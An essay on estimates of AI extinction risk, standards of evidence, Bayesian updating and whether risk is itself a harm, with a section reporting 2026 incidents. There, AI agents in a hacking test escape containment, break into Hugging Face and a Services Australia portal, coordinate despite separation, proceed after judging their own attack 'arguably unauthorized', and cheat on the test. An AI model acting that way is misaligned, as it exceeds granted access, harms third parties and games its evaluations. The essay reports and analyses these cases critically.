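Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also counts against low estimates, so a company can't quote one in a million to reassure people. They concede that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, "it may be too late". They reply that governments have to choose which risks to worry about, and that they don't worry much about an alien invasion. But unlike an alien invasion, superintelligence is something several large companies are trying to bring about.

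### The estimates as they stand

Despite all this, many people have put numbers on the risk. The latest large survey of researchers comes from AI Impacts, which has been asking them about the future of AI since 2016. The researchers answered in December 2024 and the results came out in September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian account, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, spent months trying to persuade each other. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a newer project in which AI systems do the forecasting. Here are some of the results, along with some individual estimates.

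| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | By when | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) | Normal Tech |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% (median) | Normal Tech |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | No date | 10% (median), 18.3% (mean) | Portfolio |
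| AI systems, 2026 | AI kills roughly a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% | Harford |
| Nine expert forecasters, 2023 | AI kills most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% | The Irish Times |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% | CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* |

No two of the sources' estimates cover quite the same thing. The researchers' 10% includes a permanent loss of power as well as extinction, and has no deadline, so it isn't their probability that everyone will die. Hubinger's figure, which some accounts have credited to Jacob Coxon, covers only extinction.

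The survey has other weaknesses. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the people replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the result is too high. The survey probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences that supplied the addresses. The answers depended on wording too. When AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the researchers' answers gave even odds by 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

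Averages also hide how far people disagree. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey put the chance at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more, and he concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known people, from under 0.01% (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). An average can depend more on who is asked than on anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put a similar question to people attending a talk on the subject at Harvard, and their median answer before the event was around 50%.

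A broad definition of catastrophe also raises estimates of its likelihood. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, civilization-scale damage to privacy, or a loss of more than $100 billion, so a computer failure that expensive would count.

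### What the companies told New York

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta about AI safety. Its speaker, Julie Menin, asked each of them to quantify the worst-case risk. None could, according to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026). Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied, "I don't know", as ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports. She added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

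If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, "I don't know" was the honest answer. Menin still had a point, because a regulator who can't get a number needs other information, such as what the company has tested and what result would make it stop. Dwyer did offer a rule, which was that companies should not train a model unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. That is a stricter standard than most critics of the industry would expect a company to volunteer.

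People who had left the companies were more willing to give estimates. Coxon testified that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Two days before the hearing, Irving (2026) wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that the chance of smarter-than-human AI killing everyone was about 50%.

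These witnesses' knowledge of the laboratories is good evidence about how the companies work, but weaker evidence about whether a machine that nobody has built would escape control and what it would do next.

### Four quiet years

People who find such forecasts absurd often point out that nothing of the kind has happened. How strongly this counts against a forecast depends on what it predicted, and can be calculated with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

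Take two hypotheses and start by giving each a probability of 50%. According to one, AI is safe and there is no chance of a catastrophe. According to the other, there is a 2% chance of one every year. Four years then pass quietly. If AI is safe, four quiet years were certain. If the risk is 2% a year, their probability was 0.98 multiplied by itself four times, or about 0.92. The new probability of the risky hypothesis is its share of the total:

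(0.5 × 0.92) / (0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.48

Four years without a catastrophe have lowered the probability of the risky hypothesis from 50% to 48%. If the risk under that hypothesis were instead 50% a year, the probability of four quiet years would be 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, and the same calculation would lower the hypothesis's probability from 50% to about 6%.

"It hasn't happened" is a strong reply to someone who said that disaster was imminent, but a very weak one to someone who said that there was a small chance of it each year. Even a 2% yearly risk adds up to an 87% chance of catastrophe within a century, yet someone who began 50% confident in that estimate would need about 146 years without a catastrophe to become only 5% confident in it. Hubinger's 10% in ten years is roughly 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly, and four years without a catastrophe would be very little evidence against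 it.

He probably doesn't spread it evenly. He also wrote that the risk from present models is low and that he is worried about superintelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*. Someone who thinks the danger begins only when superintelligence exists expects quiet years until then, and so does someone who thinks AI will always be safe. Quiet years before superintelligence therefore can't favour either view, and an estimate of 50% should stay where it is.

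The choice of even odds at the start was arbitrary, though, and it affects the answer more than the evidence does. A sceptic who began by giving the risky hypothesis 1% would give it 0.92% after four quiet years. He and the person who began at 50% would still be almost as far apart as before, despite having seen the same evidence. When evidence is this thin, a forecaster's answer mostly reflects what he believed beforehand, which is another form of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint.

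The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster when it broke apart in 1986, and its good record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. Suppose an engineer had started with even odds between a safe shuttle and one with a 10% chance of disaster on each flight. After nine successful flights, the engineer should still have given the dangerous hypothesis a 28% probability, and the warnings were further evidence for it. People can learn far more from warnings and small failures than from the absence of a catastrophe. Harford therefore sees an advantage in the AI forecasting project's predictions of smaller losses of life and money, because people can check them and may learn something about the larger ones.

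### Asking for too much evidence

The Challenger example comes from *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). They don't oppose the use of evidence, but they think a rule of "no regulation without strong evidence" tends to keep that evidence from appearing. Companies decide what to disclose, so a government that waits for proof may be relying on people who have good reasons not to supply it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft dealt with the fault without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise companies against writing dangers down, since an engineer's worried email may turn up later in court.

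Casper and colleagues then turn to the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, where industries under threat of regulation kept saying that the science was not ready. They set old quotations beside new ones and invite the reader to guess which is which. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress at a tobacco hearing to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the scientific base for climate action "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, opposing California's AI bill, complained of its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". The criminologist Ruth McKie has already applied Sykes and Matza's techniques of neutralization to organizations that oppose action on climate change.

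The resemblance is a good reason for suspicion, but it can't show that Lofgren was wrong. By 1965 there were large studies of smokers, and smoking had already killed a great many people. Early climate scientists were more like people who worry about AI, because they were predicting damage that nobody had yet detected. But they could rely on atmospheric physics, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligent machine would behave. Casper and colleagues also chose disputes in which the feared harm turned out to be real. The same words must have been sensible in many disputes over dangers that came to nothing, but people seldom write histories of those disputes.

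We can learn more from who asks for proof, and what they do while waiting for it, than from how they word the request. S. J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run its campaign of delay before turning against it, later wrote that insisting on proof from science is "always a formula for inaction and delay", and that guilty parties tend to respond this way before they try anything else. But innocent people ask for proof too. A better sign of neutralization is that the speaker never says what evidence would be enough, or says so and then asks for more when it arrives. A speaker who names the evidence in advance and helps gather it is not neutralizing.

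### Asking for too little

A low standard of evidence also leads to absurd results. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that once human extinction appears on one side of a calculation, "almost any cost on the other side becomes tolerable". A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, so anyone with a story that has a one-in-a-million chance of being true could demand sacrifices on the scale of a small war. Hardly any technology would be allowed, because someone can tell such a story about most of them.

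The rule that forbids building a technology because of an imagined disaster would also forbid stopping it, since we can imagine disasters that could follow from stopping, such as a plague that a better medical AI would have cured. Narayanan and Kapoor add the political objection that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could accept, and a number that nobody can explain isn't one.

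The Homeland Security News Wire article instead uses the example of the Manhattan Project. In 1942 its scientists worried that an atomic explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere, which would have been among the worst catastrophes possible. The danger was hypothetical, but they investigated it while continuing to work on the bomb. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that it could not. The test went ahead in 1945.

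The fear that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was speculative, but the scientists were still responsible for investigating it before the test. They had equations that could settle the question. AI developers have no such equations yet, so an investigation of AI may well end without an answer.

### Unknown is not the same as low

People often carry on as before whether the claim is "we don't know" or "it's very unlikely", but the two should lead to different behaviour. Suppose an engineer has inspected one lift and found that its cable has a one-in-a-million chance of failing this year, while nobody has inspected the lift beside it. It is sensible to ride in the first lift but to have the second inspected before using it, even though it may be just as safe.

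Hegemon's *We're all going to die?* makes the same distinction in economic terms, where risk means the odds are known and uncertainty means there are too few cases to calculate them. An AI catastrophe is a case of uncertainty, so a figure such as 10% expresses how confident somebody feels and has little in common with lottery odds.

Someone who is unsure which forecasters to believe should not put the risk near zero. Suppose he is 90% sure that the superforecasters of 2022 were right to put it at 0.38%, and gives the other 10% to the AI experts' estimate of 3%. His own estimate should be about 0.64%, or one chance in 156. Narayanan and Kapoor would rightly say that an average of guesses is still a guess. But he would need to be almost certain that the experts were wrong to reach a negligible number, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't justify that certainty.

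The catastrophe is therefore speculative in the sense that nobody can calculate its chance, but the claim that the chance is negligible is unsupported. Being unable to calculate the chance excuses very little. Calling the catastrophe speculative as an excuse is the "gravity disclaimer" on Kaptein and van Helvoort's list, and it is a poor excuse for a person who could find out more and has chosen not to.

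The amount of evidence a claim of future catastrophe needs depends on what the claim is used to justify. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it, much as banning a food ingredient differs from requiring that it be listed on the packet. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate but not decisive reason to delay bans. But they argue that ignorance is a reason to adopt rules that produce information, such as requirements to register large models, report accidents and let outsiders assess the risks.

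Nobody needs an exact probability of catastrophe to justify asking a company to write down what it has tested. It's enough that informed people can describe how things might go wrong and can't rule it out. An alien invasion doesn't meet this standard, and neither do most one-in-a-million scenarios. About half of the researchers in the December 2024 survey put the chance of the worst outcomes from AI at 10% or more. Their estimates may be poor measurements of the risk, but they show that the worry isn't confined to cranks.

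Casper and colleagues consider the objections that such rules would burden developers and lead to harsher rules. They reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if a legislature does go further, it will be because of what it learned from the information rather than because of the paperwork. They may underestimate the burden on small companies, since a duty that is trivial for Google could be heavy for a start-up. Thresholds based on cost or computing power can spare most small firms, although, as they admit, both are crude measures of danger.

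Developers should bear most of the burden of investigating, because they create the risk, expect to profit from it, and alone have full access to the models. The people who might be harmed can't run the tests, so it would be odd to require them to prove they are in danger before anyone has to check. Requiring developers to prove that nothing could ever go wrong would amount to a ban, because nobody can prove that about anything. Dwyer's "extremely strong case" is a lower standard than proof, but it is still hard to meet for the machines that worry Hubinger.

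But developers can't be the only judges of their own case. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Anthropic's August assessment described the risk of catastrophe from its models as low, but that the company was less confident of this than before. Outsiders can't evaluate that rating unless they can see the work behind it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York council that companies are unusually likely to think they have solved a safety problem when they have only applied "some duct tape that will fall off later". He gave the example of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. They had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", he said, and it took OpenAI days to find out what they had done.

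## Injuries that AI has already caused

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, noticed the break-in of July 2026 before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Several similar cases came to light that year, so the claim that nobody has suffered an injury yet is false if it covers any injury at all. It is true of mass death, but that doesn't settle whether the smaller injuries are a sign of larger ones to come.

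### Break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models working as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached "a limited set of internal datasets" and several of the credentials its services use. Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing whose agents had done it.

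OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this publicly the next day. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. A week later the company added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. By late August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) was calling the attack a "warning shot" and acknowledging that the agents had obtained "limited private data". Most of the agents already had the answer they were looking for, and the rest of the attack did not improve their scores.

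A few weeks earlier, on 19 June Australian time, another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It retrieved non-public statistics and read parts of the agency's internal files, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI later told the agency it had found no evidence that the model had "accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". By October, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and had confirmed that the agents had reached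 data in at least five Australian government websites.

Anthropic has had cases of its own, in which AI agents hacked other organizations' websites, as Information Age also reports.

On 2 December the American senator Bernie Sanders gave a longer list in a statement printed by NDTV Profit, adding recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email to the Medicare case. He didn't say what had caused the disruptions, and an outage can't be counted as an injury by AI unless its cause is known. People who warn about AI can exaggerate injuries as easily as others can play them down, and Sanders did so when he said that the agent had "hacked into the nation's healthcare system", because the system was a statistics portal.

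The confirmed cases are still injuries in the everyday sense. Hugging Face lost control of private data and spent time and money cleaning up, so it was worse off than if the agents had stayed within their permitted environment. Services Australia lost less, but its staff had to find and close the security hole, and the government set up a taskforce and a review. Nobody died, and there is no evidence that any patient lost a medical record.

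### An injury that the victim did not notice

An AI agent broke into Services Australia's systems, and the agency did not know for almost three months. During that time, any staff member who said that no AI agent had ever done so would have been sincere but wrong. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, but the company did not report it until 2.42 am on 10 September, when it emailed an address that the agency uses for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff read the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office found out nine days after OpenAI sent it.

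Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Sykes and Matza observed that, for the offender, whether an act is wrong may depend on whether anyone has "clearly been hurt". In this case the hurt was clear only to OpenAI, whose agent had caused it, and the company told nobody in Australia for a month.

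The reliability of the claim that AI has hurt nobody therefore depends on how well such harm is reported. Fortune (2026) noted in September that no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose the most serious risks to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst ones within two. OpenAI had sent the European Commission a report on another case, in which its agents took over a German wiki, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived. The company discussed the wiki in public only after Reuters wrote about it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. It then said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour.

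A company can also make a denial of injury more credible by searching for injuries before denying them. At the Sydney hearing Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for break-ins at Australian government websites. "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked," he said, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Outsiders still have to take Anthropic's word for the search. OpenAI is reviewing its own tests back to November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and may well find more.

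### Whether small incidents are evidence of large ones

A small injury or a near miss is evidence about the chance of a catastrophe to the extent that the two would have causes in common. At a nuclear power station, a worker's fall from a ladder is very weak evidence about the chance of a meltdown, while a stuck valve in the cooling system is much stronger evidence, even if nobody gets hurt, because a stuck valve could start a meltdown.

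People who see the Hugging Face attack as a warning point to what the agents did without instructions. The agents divided up the work, took over goals from one another, and communicated even though many of their test environments were meant to keep them apart. One agent described the attack in its recorded reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", but the agents went ahead. OpenAI says they took "dangerous actions that no human directed" and, according to CyberScoop, concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

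On the other reading, the breach resulted from poor management at OpenAI. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) found significant gaps in how the company monitored and governed its tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly reports that a team inside OpenAI had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May. The people who responded to an outage in early July did not grasp how significant this was, and they let the tests resume. OpenAI had also switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. If that is the whole explanation, the remedy is better security and monitoring.

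The disagreement comes down to how likely such a break-in would have been if AI were going to turn out fine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody gives a 10% chance to the view that developers will fail to control much more capable agents, and 90% to the view that they will manage. She thinks that an attack like July's had an 80% chance of happening by now on the first view and a 40% chance on the second. After the attack, her 10% should rise to

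(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.18

She now thinks failure nearly twice as likely as before, though still unlikely. A colleague who thinks that careless security would have produced the same attack on either view gives it the same probability both times, and his 10% should not move. (In the same way, the quiet years discussed earlier count for nothing when both views predict them.)

An investigation can help settle which of them is right. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to ask whether the agents in such a case tried to deceive people, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. The investigators should also find out whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes will remove the cause. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

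OpenAI's published findings so far partly support each reading. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. During the attack, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. An engineer might conclude that a persistent machine should not be given an impossible problem without a way to stop, and people can fix that. But when OpenAI looked back with better monitoring tools after the attack, it also found that cheating and forbidden communication had become more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating.

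Poor security is not a very reassuring explanation, just as depositors would not be reassured to learn that their bank was robbed because it left the vault open. The argument for extinction set out earlier assumes that a machine's goals will conflict with ours and that its makers won't notice in time. The July attack is a small example of both. It is much weaker evidence for the later steps, in which nobody can stop the machine and it kills everyone. Hugging Face stopped the agents on its own systems, OpenAI deactivated the main model, and all the evidence suggests that the agents were after the answers to a test. The attack doesn't supply the step that Gary Marcus finds missing, from a machine with a motive to the death of every human being. It is stronger evidence for the risk of lesser disasters, which don't require that step.

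### Excuses after somebody is hurt

Once people know about an injury, a speaker can no longer simply say that nobody got hurt. In Cohen's terms, literal denial gives way to interpretive denial. The speaker admits the event but says, perhaps correctly, that the damage was minor, that staff contained it, or that someone set up the test wrongly.

The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the Medicare break-in unacceptable, and his government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). He also described the hack as minor, as HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports. That description would have been an excuse if OpenAI had used it to explain why it took a month to write an email, but Albanese had not committed the break-in and was announcing a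 new regulator at the time.

A claim that harm was contained depends on whose losses the speaker counts. OpenAI wrote that the July events had not affected its customers' data or its products. Its customers were entitled to know that, but the agents had broken into other people's systems. The company also described Hugging Face's losses in the same post.

Blaming a badly configured test is a different kind of excuse, a denial of responsibility. A bad configuration may explain how an agent reached a real organization, but it doesn't excuse much, because whoever lets a model practise hacking also has to make sure that the targets are simulated.

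Kwon's testimony on 6 October shows that a person can state mitigating facts without using them as an excuse. He told the committee that the Medicare break-in was accidental and "not super sophisticated". But he opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, and said, "Our response here was not good enough." He explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, but he rejected that reason for delay, saying that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

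The admission came late and required fairly little of OpenAI. Albanese had made the break-in public less than two weeks earlier, and OpenAI's written apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), came out on 28 September. Sam Altman declined to attend the hearing. Nobody expects OpenAI to face legal consequences, since the police have opened no investigation. Kwon apologized for the break-in and the silence afterwards, but not for building the model, which nobody had asked him to regret. The company's later actions are better evidence that it was sincere. When it found that an agent had got into a New South Wales government system, it told the state within 48 hours, and it supports a law that would make such disclosure mandatory.

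### Future victims and present ones

Many critics of the AI companies think the real denial of injury is in talk about people who might die one day, because it draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. If they are right, the companies don't need to deny today's victims, because nobody is paying attention to them.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that when the subject is AI, executives shift the discussion to the end of civilization. He contrasts this with the tobacco companies' calls for more research, and notes that experts for Meta and YouTube argued much as the tobacco companies had in a recent lawsuit over addictive design. His main example is from 2023, when Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in building new language models and then did not pause. European politicians were negotiating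 the AI Act at the time. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the companies' warning about extinction, and a few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, admits that the companies probably had no secret plan. He thinks they saw that the story worked. The events he describes fit that explanation, but they also fit the possibility that von der Leyen believed the warning and gave way on the Act because companies and governments had complained about its cost.

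Ball argues that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions the rest of us cannot understand. He therefore thinks the best reply to the warnings is to address their framing rather than the probabilities. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". But Jacob Coxon, whose warning started the dispute, had just resigned, and Geoffrey Hinton, another of Ball's examples, left Google so that he could speak more freely. Although companies may profit from such warnings, these two men are unlikely to be speaking on their behalf.

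*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) traces the charge that talk of extinction distracts from AI's current harms back to at least 2023. That year the computer scientist Timnit Gebru said that the people warning of extinction were the same people who had put large sums into AI companies, and a *Nature* editorial complained that talk of doomsday let a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion. But Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, also said that AI's current problems deserved people's full attention. He had his own reasons to prefer that subject, since his company was trying to build more powerful models.

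AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* makes a more careful case. AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously, but it objects to multiplying a small chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people, because no present injury, however cruel, can then outweigh the result. This is a good objection to the arithmetic, but people can worry about extinction without counting future people. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive today comes to about 80 million expected deaths. AlgorithmWatch would reply, correctly, that the 1% is a guess.

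Swoboda and colleagues break the charge into steps and find several of them unsupported. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, while people were talking about extinction. But the release of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry, and more investment need not mean less attention to present harm. Executives did sign the 2023 statement on extinction, alongside many academics and others with no shares to sell. (Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.)

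Whether worry about extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms is a question of fact, and there is little evidence on it. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out two possibilities. If the public has a fixed amount of attention for AI, attention to extinction leaves less for biased software and faked pornography. If worry about extinction makes people take AI more seriously in general, those problems may get more attention too. Häggström, a mathematician who sympathizes with those who worry about extinction, describes two early studies that favor the second possibility. Grunewald (2023) found that after the warnings of spring 2023, measures of attention to present-day harms and funding for work on them rose substantially over the rest of the year. ChatGPT was becoming famous in the same months, so the rise could have happened without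 the warnings. Friedrich (2023) avoided that problem by running an experiment, and found that people who had first read about the dangers of advanced AI gave more support to tackling present ones.

Legislatures have limited time, so they may have to choose between present and future harms in a way that survey respondents don't. The charge would be strongest if lawmakers had dropped a bill about present harms to work on future ones, but Kayser-Bril's account of the AI Act at most suggests that they did. In Australia, an injury has so far led to planned rules that would help victims of both present and future harms. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to make companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and that its new regulator will be able to impose penalties. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне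 обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ* adds that the government will consider requiring developers to give independent evaluators access.

The committee that questioned Kwon also heard from musicians and publishers who say AI companies want to train models on their work without asking. Annabelle Herd of the Australian Recording Industry Association told it that artists would be "the roadkill in the rush to this AI deal". Most of the headlines, however, were about the break-ins.

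## Whether being put at risk is itself a harm

A woman is asleep in a shared house when her housemate comes into the room with a six-chamber revolver loaded with one bullet. The housemate spins the cylinder, points the gun at her and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire. The housemate goes back to bed and never does it again. The woman sleeps through it and never finds out.

If the housemate harmed her, then "nobody got hurt" is false even though she doesn't have a scratch. According to the Risk Harm Thesis, imposing a risk of harm can itself be a harm, even if nothing further happens. A developer can admit that AI agents have stolen data and still say that the feared catastrophe has hurt nobody. But if the thesis is true, and AI developers are exposing the public to a real chance of mass death, they may already have injured almost everyone alive. Their denial of injury would then be false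 now, even if no catastrophe ever came.

The odds in the two cases aren't as far apart as one might hope. The housemate gave the sleeper about a 17% chance of death, against Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for everybody. To match the superforecasters' 0.38%, the revolver would need about 263 chambers. (The housemate also wanted nothing but a game, whereas AI developers are trying to make something useful. That bears on whether they have an excuse, but not on whether they do harm.)

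If the housemate confesses at breakfast, the sleeper may be terrified, buy a lock or move out. These harms come from learning about the risk. To find out whether a risk is itself harmful, philosophers look at cases of pure risk, such as the drunk driver who missed the woman on the crossing.

### What could have got worse

The usual test of harm, which philosophers call the counterfactual account, is whether an act leaves someone worse off than she would otherwise have been. The sleeper seems no worse off. She gets up at the usual time, feels as well as she would have felt, and goes to work. If only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, the housemate did her no harm. Anyone who thinks the housemate did harm her has to identify something besides her feelings that got worse.

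A person can plausibly be harmed without knowing it. Suppose a man's wife deceives him for thirty years and he dies without suspecting anything. Many people would say that his life went worse than he thought. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of harm as a setback to interests allows for this, since people can have a stake in something without monitoring it. He distinguished welfare interests from "ulterior" interests. Welfare interests, such as physical health and freedom from coercion, are things people need whatever else they want, while ulterior interests include writing a novel or gaining political power. The main defenders of the Risk Harm Thesis adopt his account and argue that a risk sets back a welfare interest.

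The counterfactual account has trouble when somebody else would have done the damage anyway. If a murder victim was about to be killed by someone else, the murderer leaves her no worse off than she would have been. Some philosophers therefore prefer a causal account, on which an event harms a person if it causes her to be worse off. Zhou (2024) defends a version of it in *What it means for an event to harm*. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, considers accounts that compare a person with her own earlier condition, or that depend only on whether she is badly off. None of these accounts easily shows that the sleeper was harmed, because each requires her to be badly off, or worse off, in some respect, and it isn't obvious what that could be.

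### Preferences, options and dignity

One possibility is that putting people at risk harms them by frustrating a preference. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and that exposing them to one lowers their "baseline welfare". By risk she means how often people in the same position come to harm. Suppose an airline owner neglects to repair an engine. The passengers now belong to a group of travellers who die more often than passengers of sound planes, and they would much rather be in the other group. In Finkelstein's view, the owner has harmed them by frustrating that preference, even if the plane lands safely.

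In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, Oberdiek (2012) looks instead at how a risk affects people's choices. He relies on the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that a person can run her own life only if she has a good enough range of options. If somebody hides a trap on a woodland path, a walker can no longer take that path safely, so she has fewer acceptable options even if she never meant to go that way and never hears of the trap. Oberdiek calls this a nonmaterial harm. He doesn't find it in every risk, and he accepts that a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from someone who spends his working life in a city.

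The philosopher Adriana Placani proposed in 2017 that risk can injure a person's dignity. As Rowe summarizes her view in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, someone who aims to harm another person without their consent treats them as lacking moral worth, and this sets back their interest in dignity whether or not the harm follows. The proposal fits the housemate, who points a gun at somebody's head, better than the airline owner, who only wanted to save money.

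### Wanting to be safe

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry objected to the preference account on the ground that people can prefer almost anything. On that account, the owner doesn't harm a passenger who enjoys the thrill of a failing engine, because she has no preference for the owner to frustrate. A defender of the account can accept this. Any view on which people's lives go well when they get what they want has odd implications for people with odd wants, and Finkelstein's use of the idea doesn't make that problem worse.

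She could avoid the thrill-seeker by counting only the preferences people would have if they knew all the facts. But then, as Oberdiek points out, the risk disappears. A sleeper who knew everything would know that the chamber under the hammer was empty, and she wouldn't mind the click. This objection seems to assume too much knowledge. A surgeon can tell a patient the chance of complications but not whether she will have any. Similarly, we can ask what the sleeper would want if she knew about the gun and its six chambers but not where the bullet was.

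A harder question is why the sleeper would want to be out of the path of a possible bullet. Presumably it is because she doesn't want to be shot, and nobody shot her. A man who wants a taxi only to catch a train might find no taxi but get a lift from a neighbour and catch the train anyway. Not getting the taxi did him no harm, because he never wanted it for its own sake. If frustrating a wish does harm only when the person wants the thing for its own sake, the housemate's game did the sleeper no harm.

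Some people probably do mind, for its own sake, having someone gamble with their lives. The preference account then implies that the housemate harms those people and not others who face the same gun, which is hard to believe. When people complain that nobody asked them about AI, they may be objecting to how others are treating them rather than to the probability of catastrophe, so their complaint sounds more like a charge of wrongdoing than a report of harm.

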